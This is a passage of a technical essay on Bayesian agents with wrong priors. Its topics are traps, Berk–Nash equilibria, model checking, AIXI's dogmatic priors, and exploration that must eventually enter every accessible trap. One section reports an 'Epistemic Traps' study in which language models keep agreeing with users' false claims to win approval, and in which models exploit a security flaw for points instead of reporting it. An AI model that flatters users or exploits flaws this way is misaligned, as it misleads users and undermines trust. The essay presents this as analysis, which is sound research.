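The trap bandit is good evidence about traps that a prior underweights. The agent's wrong prior contained a grain of truth. Its model was right about the size of the catastrophe, its probability on each pull and the arm that would cause it. Its only mistake was to give risky worlds a weight of 0.01, which was below the threshold of 0.04 for avoiding the trapped arm. If the loss from the catastrophe had been 10,000, the threshold would have been 0.004, and the agent would have avoided the arm with the same prior. Whether a weight is negligible therefore depends on how large the loss would be.

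The simulated catastrophe is also milder than a strict trap. After losing 1000, the agent keeps playing and can use what it has learned, but it cannot earn back the loss in the remaining rounds.

The experiment did not test a trap with zero weight, because every agent in it, even the one that plans for the worse type, had the risky worlds among its hypotheses. Without them, that agent would have planned only for safe worlds and pulled the trapped arm like the others. A Bayesian agent with zero weight on risky worlds would behave much like the one with a weight of 0.01 until the first catastrophe. The agent with 0.01 would then learn the truth in one step, but the agent with zero would be left without a posterior. If its designer had allowed for faulty readings by giving −1000 a tiny probability in every model, the agent would treat the loss as a fluke and go back to the same arm.

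### Smaller errors and earlier warnings

A prior of 0.01 where the truth is 0.99 is an extreme error, and smaller errors do less damage on average. In *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, Schapire and colleagues (2021) prove that Thompson sampling with a wrong prior earns at most about H²ε less than it would with the right one, where H is the number of rounds and ε is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two priors give to any event. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound guarantees a loss of at most 1 over 100 rounds only if the priors differ by at most 1 in 10,000. In the trap bandit, ε is 0.98, so the bound over the same 100 rounds is 9,800 even before allowing for the size of the catastrophe, which is too large to be a useful guarantee.

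The guarantee is also an average over worlds. If one world in 10,000 contains a trap and the prior leaves that world out, the average loss may be tiny, but an agent in that world can lose everything.

Too little weight on a good outcome can also stop an agent from learning. *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (2024) gives an example in which some arms succeed half the time and others, whose quality is uncertain, may succeed three quarters of the time. The prior gives each uncertain arm only a 1/T² chance of being good, where T is the number of rounds, although the true chance is much higher. With a handful of arms and a thousand rounds, Thompson sampling has roughly a one-in-a-thousand chance of ever trying an uncertain arm. It therefore keeps missing the better reward, even though its prior never ruled that reward out. Like the overly bold courier, this overly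 cautious agent sees only the evidence that its prior leads it to collect.

An agent is more likely to avoid a trap when it can learn about the danger from ordinary experience. Bengio and his co-authors tested this with a ten-armed bandit in which the arms' rewards depend on shared features, so the agent also learns about other arms when it pulls one. An arm explodes and ends the episode if its reward exceeds a set threshold, which makes the arms with the highest rewards the most dangerous. The agent starts with equal weights on all 1,024 possible reward patterns, including the true one. A safeguard blocks any action whose chance of an explosion, averaged over the posterior, exceeds a limit.

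With a strict limit, this safeguard prevented every death. Part of the reason may be that the agent stopped playing, since an episode also ends when the safeguard blocks all ten arms. With looser limits, the agent died often. Even a safeguard given the true reward pattern allowed many deaths when the limit was 10 per cent per action, because an agent that takes a 10 per cent risk 25 times has a 93 per cent chance of dying.

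Engineers meet the same problem in safe Bayesian optimisation, a method for tuning a machine by trying only settings that a statistical model predicts to be safe. The prior's length scale expresses how far apart two settings must be before their results can differ much. If it is too long, a good result at one setting makes distant settings look safe, and the algorithm may try one beyond a sudden drop. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) reports simulations in which a length scale four times too long led to safety violations in 12.57 per cent of runs.

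Many of these algorithms also need an upper bound on how irregular the unknown function can be. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) reports that an invalid bound leads to significant safety violations, and that engineers currently have no known way to derive a valid one from what they typically know about their machines.

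## Can the agent learn from experience that its models are wrong?

An engineer learns that a bound is wrong when the machine exceeds it. Many of an agent's wrong models are never tested this way, because the models guide the agent's actions and those actions determine what evidence it gets.

### Beliefs that fit the evidence they produce

Economists have worked out where this circle can come to rest. Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Berk–Nash Equilibrium*, consider agents that learn with wrong models and act on what they learn. In the simplest case, a single agent faces the same choice again and again. Let KLₐ(μ‖ν) be the KL divergence between the true consequences of action a and the consequences that model ν predicts for it. The action a is a Berk–Nash equilibrium if there are weights on the models such that

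1. a has the highest expected reward under those weights, and
2. only models with the smallest KLₐ(μ‖ν) have positive weight.

The second condition applies Berk's theorem to data that depend on the agent's action. If the agent alternates between actions, the divergence is an average over those actions, weighted by how often it takes each one. Esponda and Pouzo show that if a Bayesian agent's action settles down, it settles on an equilibrium of this kind.

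One of their examples is an overconfident worker. Suppose average output equals (talent + effort) × return, and an effort of a costs a²/2. The worker's talent is 1, but the worker is sure that it is 2. The true return is 1.5, which the worker has to learn from output. A worker who believes the return is θ expects to do best with an effort of θ.

At an effort of 1, average output is (1 + 1) × 1.5 = 3. A worker who believes in a talent of 2 infers a return of 1 from this output, since (2 + 1) × 1 = 3, and a return of 1 makes an effort of 1 the best choice. From then on, the worker's forecasts are exactly right in every period, so further output at this effort can't reveal the mistake. But an effort of 1.5 would bring in 2.625 after costs, against 2.5 now. Trying it would also reveal the mistake, because output would average 3.75 instead of the 3.5 the worker expects. The worker is sure of the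 return, however, and sees no reason to try. Caring about the future doesn't help, because the worker expects to learn nothing. Only a rule that forced exploration would produce the evidence.

Other wrong models fit badly even in equilibrium. Esponda and Pouzo describe a seller who can charge 2 or 10 and sells 34 units on average at the low price and 2 at the high one. The seller believes that sales fall with price along a straight line, but considers only lines that differ from the true one. Always charging one price makes the other look more profitable, so the seller never settles on either. In the only equilibrium, the seller mixes the two, charging the high price one time in 36. The best-fitting line then predicts sales of about 6.7 at the high price, more than three times the true average. A Bayesian seller keeps making this error because agents in this theory never doubt their models.

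### Language models and "epistemic traps"

Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, use the theory to explain why a chatbot might go on agreeing with users who are wrong, even when correcting them would earn it more approval. Let p_S be the true chance of approval for agreeing and p_H the chance for correcting. All the chatbot's models treat the two as opposites, so that if agreement wins approval with probability θ, correction does so with probability 1 − θ. For a chatbot that agrees a share π of the time, the best-fitting value is

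θ* = π·p_S + (1 − π)·(1 − p_H)

and the chatbot prefers to agree whenever θ* is above 0.5.

Suppose users approve of corrections 90 per cent of the time and of agreement 60 per cent. A chatbot that always agrees settles on θ* = 0.6, infers that users would approve of corrections only 40 per cent of the time, and keeps agreeing. One that always corrects settles on θ* = 0.1 and keeps correcting. If both approval rates are below one half, each action makes the other look better and the chatbot keeps switching. Honesty is the only possible long-run outcome when p_H is above one half and p_S is below it. Xu and colleagues use a broader notion, Berk–Nash rationalizability, to cover these cycles as well as the resting points. The rationalizable set contains all the actions that are optimal under models fitted to data from actions in that set.

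Xu and colleagues tested the predictions on six models: Qwen2.5-72B, Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 Nano. In the first experiment, a user stated something false, such as that the earth is flat, and the model chose whether to agree or correct the user. It then received a score of 0 or 1 and saw its last ten choices and scores before choosing again. The experiment included ten runs of 50 steps for each of 100 combinations of p_S and p_H, the chances that agreeing and correcting would score 1. The median rate of agreement was close to zero in all six models when only p_H was above one half, and the models almost always agreed when only p_S was. Results varied widely from run to run when both chances were high, and the models switched between agreeing and correcting most often when both were low.

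The second experiment gave the models a choice between reporting a security flaw for a certain 10 points and exploiting it for 100 points, or −100 if caught. Exploiting has the higher average score only if the chance of getting caught is below 45 per cent. Xu and colleagues varied the true chance from 0 to 100 per cent and gave the models one of three system prompts. With the "overconfident" prompt, the models exploited the flaw nearly every time, even as the true chance approached 100 per cent. With the "pessimistic" prompt, they almost never did, even when the true chance was zero. A third prompt told them to keep their estimate between 10 and 60 per cent. It produced intermediate rates of exploitation that fell as the risk rose but often stayed above zero when the risk exceeded 45 per cent.

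Xu and colleagues conclude that safety depends more on an agent's priors than on its rewards. The second experiment is weak evidence for this because the prompts dictated the supposed priors. The overconfident prompt gave the model a risk estimate below 10 per cent and included the line "you rarely update this belief, even after failures". A model that was only following these instructions would behave the same way.

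The prompt in the first experiment was neutral and told the model to look at what had earned rewards. But a learner with no misspecified prior could produce much the same pattern. Suppose it estimates each action's chance of reward separately, starts both estimates at one half, picks the action with the higher estimate, and remembers only the last ten steps. If both actions are rewarded more than half the time, it tends to stay with whichever it tried first. If both are rewarded less than half the time, it leaves each in turn and returns once it has forgotten the earlier failures. The experiments recorded the model's choices, which don't distinguish these explanations, but its predictions would. After only agreeing, a model that treats honesty and agreement as opposites should predict less approval for a correction the more approval agreement has won, while the forgetful learner's estimate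 for a correction should stay at one half.

The "trap" in the paper's title is a behaviour that sustains itself. It involves no irreversible loss, since the chatbot could correct the next user at any time and would lose only some approval by the delay. The broader equilibrium theory describes steady states. *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes* (2015) extends it to worlds where actions change the agent's situation, but requires the long-run distribution over situations to be stationary, a condition that an agent stuck at the bottom of a pit can satisfy. The theory helps here by explaining how an agent can remain wrong about an action until it takes it.

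### Checking forecasts against the data

Statisticians supplement Bayes' rule with other checks for whether a model is wrong. In a posterior predictive check, they simulate many datasets from the fitted model, choose a feature of the data, and calculate the share of simulations in which that feature is at least as extreme as in the real data. A very small share means that the model rarely produces data like those observed.

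Such a check catches several of the errors described so far. The forecaster who thinks a fair coin lands heads either 40 or 70 per cent of the time, and is almost certain of 40 after 200 flips, would get 100 or more heads in only about one simulation in 400. If the seller's model puts the standard deviation of sales at 1, the chance of selling 2 units when it predicts 6.7 is less than one in half a million. If an agent gets caught ten times out of ten, while all its models put the chance below 10 per cent each time, the probability of that outcome under any of them is less than one in ten billion.

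Whether a check reveals that a model is wrong depends on which feature of the data it tests. Suppose the model assumes fair, independent coin flips, but the coin strictly alternates between heads and tails. A check on the number of heads will pass, while a check on the number of switches will fail at once. Someone has to think of the right feature, which is easier than thinking of the right model but still requires some idea of what could be wrong.

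The check also works only if the model's predictions fail before the disaster happens. Suppose ice over a warm spring creaks on one crossing in five, and the courier's thick-ice model expects a creak on one crossing in a hundred. Under that model, the probability of two or more creaks in ten crossings is 0.4 per cent, so a second creak is a good reason to stop. But each crossing also has a one in fifty chance of sinking the van, so about 18 per cent of couriers who keep crossing would sink before hearing a second creak. If the ice never creaks, the model passes the check every time. The overconfident worker would also pass every time, because their forecasts are exactly right.

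### Switching to a rival model

A failed check doesn't tell the agent what to believe instead. Ba (2021), in *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts*, studies an agent that keeps a second model in reserve. Each model has adjustable parameters, and the agent uses one model at a time to learn and act. After every observation, it computes

λ = (probability of the data under the rival) / (probability of the data under the current model)

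averaging over each model's parameters. If λ exceeds a threshold above 1, the agent switches, and it can switch back later by the same rule.

If the rival is correct and the noise in sales has a standard deviation of 1, a single sale at the high price would typically multiply the seller's λ by tens of thousands. For the worker, by contrast, once effort has settled at 1, a correct rival forecasts the same output as the wrong model, so λ stops changing. Ba proves more generally that a model can persist against every possible rival, including the truth, if and only if it has an equilibrium where it perfectly predicts the consequences of the agent's own actions and which the agent has a positive chance of never leaving. The prior must also start close to the equilibrium belief, because some rival can always replace a model with a more spread-out prior. A later version, *Robust Misspecified Models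 and Paradigm Shifts*, adds that a simple wrong model with a concentrated prior can be harder to replace than a complicated correct one.

In one of Ba's applications, investors who are extremely pessimistic about the stock market stay out of it and never find out that they are wrong, while extreme optimists trade and gradually learn the truth. This asymmetry is much less comforting when there is a trap, because the optimist learns the truth by falling into it, while the pessimist stays safe despite being wrong.

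If the agent adds enough rivals, one will fit the noise in the data better than the true model does, so the agent can abandon even a correct model unless the threshold is high relative to the number of rivals. Ba (2025), in *Online Appendix for "Robust Misspecified Models"*, proves that if each model is scored by its best parameter and outcomes vary continuously, every model has some possible rival that can lead the agent to abandon it, however high the threshold. A high threshold makes the agent less likely to abandon a good model by chance, but the agent then needs more evidence of a danger before it acts on it.

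### Leaving room for something else

An agent can include a catch-all hypothesis, that none of its listed models is true, without anyone having to think of a specific rival model. But Bayes' rule requires the probability of each observation under every hypothesis, and the catch-all doesn't imply one.

The designer could let the catch-all spread its probability evenly. Suppose the tenant with the gas heater distinguishes ten kinds of night, and their usual model gives 91 per cent to an ordinary night and 1 per cent to each of the other nine. The catch-all gives 10 per cent to each of the ten. An unusual night then multiplies the odds of the catch-all by 10, but an ordinary night divides them by about 9. If the catch-all starts with a probability of 1 per cent, five ordinary nights reduce that probability to less than one in six million.

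To stop this decline, the catch-all would have to make the same predictions as the usual model on ordinary nights and differ only about some rare disaster. It would then keep nearly all its weight, but the designer would have to decide how bad the disaster is and which actions might cause it. If every action carries the same expected loss from the disaster, the loss doesn't change which action the agent chooses. If only some actions carry that loss, the designer has written a rough model of the trap.

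*Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) models agents that revise their beliefs about cause and effect, turning to fallback beliefs when their current models cannot explain the evidence. In one example, a colonial governor pays a bounty for dead cobras, unaware that people will breed them. The governor expects a utility of −1 with the bounty and −2 without it. After getting −5, the governor adopts a better model and withdraws the bounty. In another example, a tribe believes that the sun rises only because of its morning ritual. It expects a utility of 9 with the ritual and 0 without it, so it never skips a day and never sees the evidence that would change its mind.

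In both examples the true model is among the fallback beliefs, ready for use after a surprise. Halpern and colleagues also consider an agent that knows it may be unaware of something but cannot say what. Write s(a) for its estimate of the chance that action a leads to something its models cannot explain, and v* for its guess at the value of what would follow. It then values the action at

Val*(a) = s(a)·v* + (1 − s(a))·Val(a)

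where Val(a) is the value according to its models, with the same allowance for surprises later on.

Suppose the courier's models value the road at 100 and the ice at 105, and the courier puts the chance of a surprise at zero on the road and 2 per cent on the ice. If v*, the value assigned to a surprise, is 110, the ice is worth 105.1 and the courier crosses it. If v* is −1,000, the ice is worth 82.9 and the courier takes the road. The courier switches to the road when v* falls below about −145. So the formula can make an agent curious or cautious, depending on v*, which the agent's models do not supply. Halpern and colleagues emphasise curiosity, and note that a chance of novelty becomes attractive when the known options are poor.

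An agent might estimate s(a) and v* from its past surprises. This works if the next surprise resembles the earlier ones, but the agent survived all of those, so its record contains no fatal surprises, which matter most. Introspection can't replace the missing examples. Rathke (2026), in *Knowing that you do not know everything*, proves that an agent cannot know that its present knowledge is incomplete, given two assumptions: whatever it knows is true, and it knows whatever follows from what it knows. Let KE be the set of situations in which the agent knows that E holds, and Ω the set of all situations. The situations outside KΩ are those its knowledge fails to cover. If the agent knew that it was in one of them, it would be outside KΩ by the first assumption and inside KΩ by the second, which is impossible. Learning something new shows the agent that its earlier knowledge was incomplete,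 but it still can't know that its current knowledge is incomplete. The theorem concerns knowledge, so it doesn't forbid a probability such as s(a), but that probability has to be a guess or come from somewhere other than introspection.

### Dangers without warning signs

All these methods turn the agent's history into a decision about whether to stop. That is enough to show what they cannot do. Take a world μ with a trap that gives no warning and, as in the proof by Martin and colleagues, its safe twin μ′. If the agent acts in the same way in both, any history h without a disaster satisfies

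μ(h) ≤ μ′(h)

because each safe step is at least as probable in the twin. Now take any rule for raising an alarm, and add up the probabilities of all the disaster-free histories on which it does so. The total for μ cannot exceed the total for μ′. A rule that raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of safe worlds therefore gives a warning in time in at most 1 per cent of the dangerous ones. This holds for a predictive check, a comparison with a rival, a catch-all and an estimate of surprise, and more data or a cleverer statistic would not change it.

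An agent can learn that its models are wrong from other agents' experience. Fudenberg and Lanzani (2023), in *Which misspecifications persist*, study populations in which each generation fits its models to the previous generation's actions and outcomes. In such a population, other couriers can learn from a van that sinks through the ice, but only after that van is lost. An agent without such records can avoid the trap by refusing every action it has not seen to be safe, but it will then refuse just as often on lakes where the ice is thick.

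## Does a prior over every computable environment solve the problem?

An agent could avoid a trap without first seeing signs of it if its prior already assigned the trap enough probability. The most ambitious way to avoid leaving out any trap is to use a prior over every environment that a computer program could produce.

### AIXI and the universal prior

AIXI, the idealised agent that Martin and colleagues found growing surer of its safety the longer it survives, has such a prior. Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000, building on a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. Its model class contains every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, by printing estimates that rise towards the true figure. In the standard version, an environment ν has the weight

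w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν))

where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν. Every extra bit halves the weight. AIXI then plans with the mixture ξ of all these models, like any other Bayesian agent.

Programs can simulate the frozen lake, the gas heater and the trap bandit, so the prior gives each of them positive weight. By the merging theorem, AIXI's forecasts of the results of its own actions become accurate. But Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that this holds only on-policy, so AIXI may not learn what other actions would have brought. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), AIXI is optimal in the sense that no agent earns more reward on average over the class, weighted by the prior, though another agent may earn more in any particular environment.

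The class still leaves out environments that no single program can approximate to arbitrary precision, such as a coin whose bias is an incomputable number. This does little harm to forecasts of the next flip, because the class contains coins with biases arbitrarily close to the true one. Also, nothing in current physics suggests that the real world is incomputable.

A more serious limit is that no program can compute the universal prior, so any agent people could build needs an approximation or a smaller class. One computable substitute, the speed prior, gives less weight to programs that run for a long time. Its learning guarantee covers only environments whose probabilities a program can estimate fairly quickly (in polynomial time). A class small enough to compute with may leave out the trap.

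Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, lists two well-known problems with the prior: it is incomputable, and the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language or, in the theory, on the universal machine that runs the programs. The choice of language can be ruinous for an agent, but it does no lasting harm to a forecaster. A program that translates one language into another has a fixed length, so changing the language changes the bound on mistakes only by a constant, and Neth notes that priors based on different machines converge as the data accumulate.

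### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter show this by constructing, for almost any behaviour, a universal prior that locks AIXI into it. Here, a universal prior is any prior that gives every environment in the class positive weight, whether or not the weights follow the formula above.

Take any policy π that a program can compute, such as always pulling the left arm of a two-armed slot machine. Define an environment ν that copies the mixture ξ, with the same probabilities for every observation and reward, until the agent takes an action that differs from π. From that step on, ν pays 0 for ever. Then mix the two:

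ξ′ = ½·ν + (ε/2)·ξ

where ε is a small positive number. Scaled to add up to 1, the weights are 1/(1 + ε) on ν and ε/(1 + ε) on ξ, or about 99 per cent and 1 per cent if ε is 0.01. The new prior is still universal, because ξ contains every environment in the class.

No experience that the agent gains by following π can lower the weight of ν. After any such history h, ν(h) equals ξ(h), so Bayes' rule leaves the odds between them unchanged. The agent could learn that the threat is empty only by defying it. If it departs from π, it expects 0 with weight 1/(1 + ε) and at most 1 with the remaining weight, so

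value of departing ≤ ε/(1 + ε) < ε

If the agent keeps to π, it expects V(π, ξ | h), because ν and ξ agree about what happens under π. This gives the theorem that, after any history h consistent with π for which V(π, ξ | h) is above ε, the next action of π is the only optimal one. Leike and Hutter call this prior dogmatic because the fear of hell makes the agent conform to an arbitrary ideology.

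With an ε of 0.01, the agent keeps choosing an arm with an average reward of 0.02 as long as it expects more than 0.01 from it, even if the other arm always gives a reward of 1. Leike and Hutter also consider a bit-prediction policy that gets only every third bit right. With the matching dogmatic prior, AIXI does no better than this policy and therefore worse than random guessing.

The same prior would hardly hurt a forecaster. When ε is 0.01, the prior cuts the weight of the true environment by a factor of at most 101. If every model makes definite forecasts, this raises the limit on the number of mistakes, log₂(1/w(μ)), by less than seven. Whatever it believes, a forecaster receives the data that would correct it, but an agent that holds the dogma never collects them.

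The result is stronger for an agent with a finite lifetime, which ignores all rewards after some step m. For any policy, computable or not, some universal prior makes that policy's actions the only optimal ones throughout the agent's life. Only finitely many histories fit into m steps, so a program can store the policy as a table. The policy also has a positive value under ξ after each of these histories, because ξ includes worlds that give rewards whatever the agent does, so it is enough to choose an ε below the smallest of these values. An agent with the resulting prior enters a trap if the policy leads into one in the true environment, even though the prior contains a grain of truth.

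Leike and Hutter also construct a universal prior that makes an agent with a finite lifetime of m steps indifferent between all possible actions. The machine that defines this prior reads m random bits before each program and swaps the agent's two possible actions at every step where the corresponding bit is 1. The program then receives a random sequence of actions whatever the agent chooses, so all policies have the same expected value.

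Leike and Hutter call these machines unnatural. Their results show that giving every computable environment positive weight doesn't guarantee sensible behaviour, but not that a typical universal prior is dogmatic. Excluding such machines would need a definition of a natural machine, and they found none that works. One could require that the machine run programs written for some accepted machine with only a few extra bits. The dogmatic machine passes this test, since it needs only 7 extra bits when ε is 0.01, and somebody would still have to choose the accepted machine. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still gives the dogmatic prior as a notable example of how AIXI can fail to become optimal.

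### A trap with too little weight

A dogmatic prior can keep an agent out of danger if the policy it enforces happens to be cautious. In the mirror case, the prior gives a trap too little weight to deter the agent, as with the courier and the spring. If models with a total weight of ρ predict that a new action will lower the agent's value by L, and all the others predict that it will raise the value by g, the agent takes the action when

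(1 − ρ)·g > ρ·L, or equivalently ρ < g/(g + L)

If the agent's present course is worth 0.90, the new action is worth 0.95 if it is safe, and the trap is worth 0, then g is 0.05 and L is 0.90. The agent takes the action whenever ρ is below about 5.3 per cent. Values lie between 0 and 1, so L cannot exceed 1, and an agent whose ρ is below g/(g + 1) will take the action however bad the trap is.

Some universal priors have weights like these. Leike and Hutter put a weight of 0.999 on one environment from a pair like Kosoy's and 0.001 on ξ. The other environment, which has the actions swapped, still has positive weight as part of ξ, but if it is the true environment, the agent takes the fatal action at the first step.

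The standard weights can also make a particular trap look negligible. A program for a lake with thick ice everywhere is shorter than one that adds a warm spring that thins the ice at one spot. If the spring takes 20 more bits to describe, which is less than three characters of ordinary text, the lake with the spring starts with about a millionth of the weight of the lake without it. The combined weight of all possible traps may be much larger. But for each trap there is a program of similar length that puts a large reward in its place, so the formula does not favour traps over rewards.

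### Does exploration repair a bad prior?

An agent could break out of a dogma by trying the forbidden action to see what happens. A Bayesian agent does this only while it expects the information to be worth more than the reward it gives up. Cohen and colleagues give an example with a discount factor of 0.9. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, and the agent assigns a probability of one half to its giving 0 forever. At the start, a single test raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. But after a failed test at step 100, the agent puts the chance that the action will ever give a reward at only 1 in 103. A plan that includes another test is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent never tries again and will not find out if the rewards start at step 200.

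Nothing is wrong with the prior in this example. Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that AIXI fails to approach the optimal value in some computable environments, for much the same reason. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) calls such failures somewhat surprising, because people normally assume that Bayesian agents explore in a principled way. Leike and Hutter mention one exception, in which the agent does become optimal if it plans ever further ahead and its class contains only ergodic environments whose latest observation is enough to predict what comes next. In that class, however, the agent can recover from every mistake.

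The standard that AIXI fails to meet is asymptotic optimality. Let V*(μ | h) be the best value that any policy can obtain in μ after history h. A policy π is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment μ in the class,

V*(μ | h) − V(π, μ | h) → 0

with probability 1 as the history grows. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the gap goes to zero only on average over time.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, constructed an agent called Inq that meets the strong standard, assuming that the true environment has positive weight and that the agent does not become more farsighted over time. Inq considers experiments of every length, and is more likely to start one the more information it expects from it. The probability of exploring shrinks to zero, but slowly enough that Inq never stops exploring permanently. Its choices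 have to be partly random because no deterministic policy can meet the strong standard in all computable environments. Inq can escape a dogmatic prior because its experiments include defying the dogma, which would test the threat.

### The price of trying everything

In their later paper on curiosity, Cohen and colleagues assume that no course of action in the true environment has a value that approaches 1, which they call the No Heaven assumption. Under this assumption, they prove that if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then for any event E, with probability 1, either E happens or E becomes inaccessible. An event stays accessible if the agent keeps returning to some recognisable kind of situation where a computable plan of fixed length would bring the event about with at least some fixed probability. If E is the agent's own destruction, the agent will eventually either destroy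 itself or lose the ability to do so.

The proof depends on showing that the agent must keep trying everything. Suppose the agent keeps coming to the edge of a pit but only ever jumps in n times. Consider an environment ν that matches the true one until jump n + 1 and then gives a reward of 1 forever. If a program can simulate the true environment, another can simulate ν, so ν is in the class. It also fits everything the agent ever observes.

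The agent therefore acts in ν just as it does in the true environment and never makes the extra jump. At the edge of the pit in ν, the best value is 1, while the agent's value stays below 1 by the No Heaven assumption. This gap never closes, so the agent is not asymptotically optimal in ν, which contradicts the premise. So the agent must keep jumping for as long as it keeps coming to the edge. If each jump destroys it with probability at least p, its chance of surviving N jumps is at most (1 − p)^N, which goes to zero as N grows.

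The heaven in this proof is the counterpart of the hell in the dogmatic prior. Both environments match everything the agent has seen and differ only in what follows an action it hasn't taken, so the agent can't rule out either one without taking that action. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question.

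For weakly asymptotically optimal agents, Cohen and colleagues prove the slightly weaker result that either E happens or the opportunities to cause it become too rare to fill a lasting share of the agent's time. The theorem does not cover agents that only come close to optimal, such as the one in *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026), which gets within ε of the best value if its predictor has a grain of truth. The same argument should apply to such an agent wherever its value stays below 1 by clearly more than ε, but they do not treat that case.

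The theorem sets no time limit, because asymptotic optimality ignores any finite number of steps. An agent could act cautiously for a million years and still meet the standard. An event can also become inaccessible for a benign reason, such as someone fencing off the pit. Cohen and colleagues call an agent incapacitated once an event is inaccessible to it, because they argue that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its power to act before it could no longer destroy itself. That argument is plausible for destruction in general, but less so for a single pit.

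Exploration can also be reckless when the agent's forecasts are right. Leike and Hutter note that BayesExp, a weakly asymptotically optimal agent, has to take exploratory actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Widening the prior does not remove this requirement, because the optimality guarantee then has to hold in more environments, including those where the next dangerous action leads to very high reward. Cohen and colleagues find it reasonable that AIXI may stop exploring when the risk no longer seems worth it. But AIXI judges the risk from its prior and the actions it has already tried, so once it stops exploring, it depends on its prior for everything it has not tested. An agent that never stops exploring will eventually enter every trap that stays within its reach, unless it leaves the exploring to a mentor, as Ebtekar and Cohen propose.

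## Can a prior contain a world with other agents like the one that holds it?

The universal prior covers every environment that a program can simulate, but no program can compute AIXI itself. When two AIXI agents share a world, neither one's model class therefore contains the environment it faces. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* calls this typical. A Bayesian agent has to compute the predictions of all its models and plan against their mixture, so it usually needs more computing power than any environment in its class. The class then excludes both the agent and others like it, and adding models of more physical hazards would not change that.

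### A small class that works

Game theorists encountered this problem first. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 0.75 if both cooperate and 0.25 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the other gets 0. They repeat this game forever. The policy πₜ cooperates for t rounds or until the other player defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. The policy π∞ defects only after the other player has defected.

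A player whose prior covers only these policies does best to cooperate until it is sure enough that its partner is about to defect, and then to defect forever. This strategy is itself one of the policies πₜ, whatever the weights in the prior. If two such players face each other, each one's prior therefore includes the other's policy.

The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large class of policies with this property. In the version that *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* gives, a class P solves the problem if every player can have a prior such that

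1. whichever policies from P the others follow, the prior rules out nothing that can then happen, and
2. some policy that is optimal under the prior is itself in P.

Giving every policy in P a positive weight satisfies the first condition. The second is harder to meet, and a small addition to P can break it. Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Once it is added to P, the best reply can be to cooperate right after the partner has defected, because that ends the retaliation, but no policy in the enlarged P ever does this.

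A class that met both conditions would explain how rational players come to understand each other. Kalai and Lehrer (1993) proved in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* that Bayesian players with a grain of truth learn to predict each other's play in an infinitely repeated game. Their play also approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which each policy is a best reply to the others. More exactly, for every ε above zero there is, with probability 1, a time after which play stays close to that of an equilibrium where no player could gain more than ε by changing policy. Each player must know its own payoffs, see everyone's actions and maximise its expected discounted reward, but it need not know the others' payoffs.

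### Why computable policies are not enough

The game of matching pennies shows why the natural candidate for P, the class of all policies a program can compute, fails. In this game, two players each show heads or tails. The matcher gets 1 if the sides agree, the other player gets 1 if they differ, and the loser gets 0.

Suppose the matcher gives every computable policy a positive weight, and its optimal policy s is deterministic and computable. Another program can then run s and always show the opposite side. The matcher loses every round against this policy, s′. Since s′ is computable, the matcher's prior contains it, so the matcher's forecasts of its own rewards become accurate and it comes to expect almost nothing from s. But tossing a coin would win half the rounds on average against any opponent. This contradicts the optimality of s, so s cannot be computable.

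The argument still applies if s makes random choices. A random choice can be optimal only if every option it might pick is equally good, so a program could replace it with a fixed choice.

The problem can arise even without uncertainty about the opponent. Zame and Nachbar (1996), in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games*, showed that in many repeated games, including the prisoner's dilemma, some computable strategies have no computable best reply. A player limited to computable policies could therefore know such an opponent's program exactly and still be unable to play optimally against it.

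### Two impossibility results

Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, turned the argument about s and s′ into a general theorem, and Nachbar (2005), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, extended it. Suppose each player has a set of policies that the other takes seriously. In a large class of repeated games, no beliefs make all three of the following true:

- Learnability: if both players choose from these sets, each learns to predict the course of play.
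- Richness: if a policy is in a set, so are simple variants of it, such as the same policy with heads and tails swapped, and so is a deterministic version of any policy that randomises.
- Consistency: each player's set contains a best reply to that player's own beliefs.

The 1996 theorem covers games in which neither player has a weakly dominant action, meaning one that is at least as good as any other whatever the opponent does. The players must care little about the future, except in matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors, where the theorem holds however patient they are. It does not cover the prisoner's dilemma, because defecting is dominant in a single round.

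*Belief Learning*, a survey article, illustrates the theorem with players who each believe that the other remembers only the last k rounds. These beliefs are learnable and rich, but the best reply to them requires a memory of more than k rounds. Each player therefore ends up with a policy that the other has ruled out, however large k is.

Nachbar claims only that caution about the opponent can't guarantee successful learning, not that learning must fail. Norman (2022) narrows the result further by pointing out that players need to be able to learn optimal play, not every policy in the set. With this weaker requirement, the conditions are compatible in many of Nachbar's games, including coordination games, where players gain by matching each other's choices. Matching pennies is harder because each player gains by being unpredictable to the other.

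Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, reached a negative result without restricting the players' priors, learning rules or patience. They assume instead that each player's payoffs vary slightly, by amounts drawn once from a continuous distribution, and that only the player concerned knows the result. Suppose matching on heads is worth 0.8 to the matcher and matching on tails 0.7. If the matcher cares only about the current round and forecasts heads with probability q, it is indifferent only if

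0.8·q = 0.7·(1 − q)

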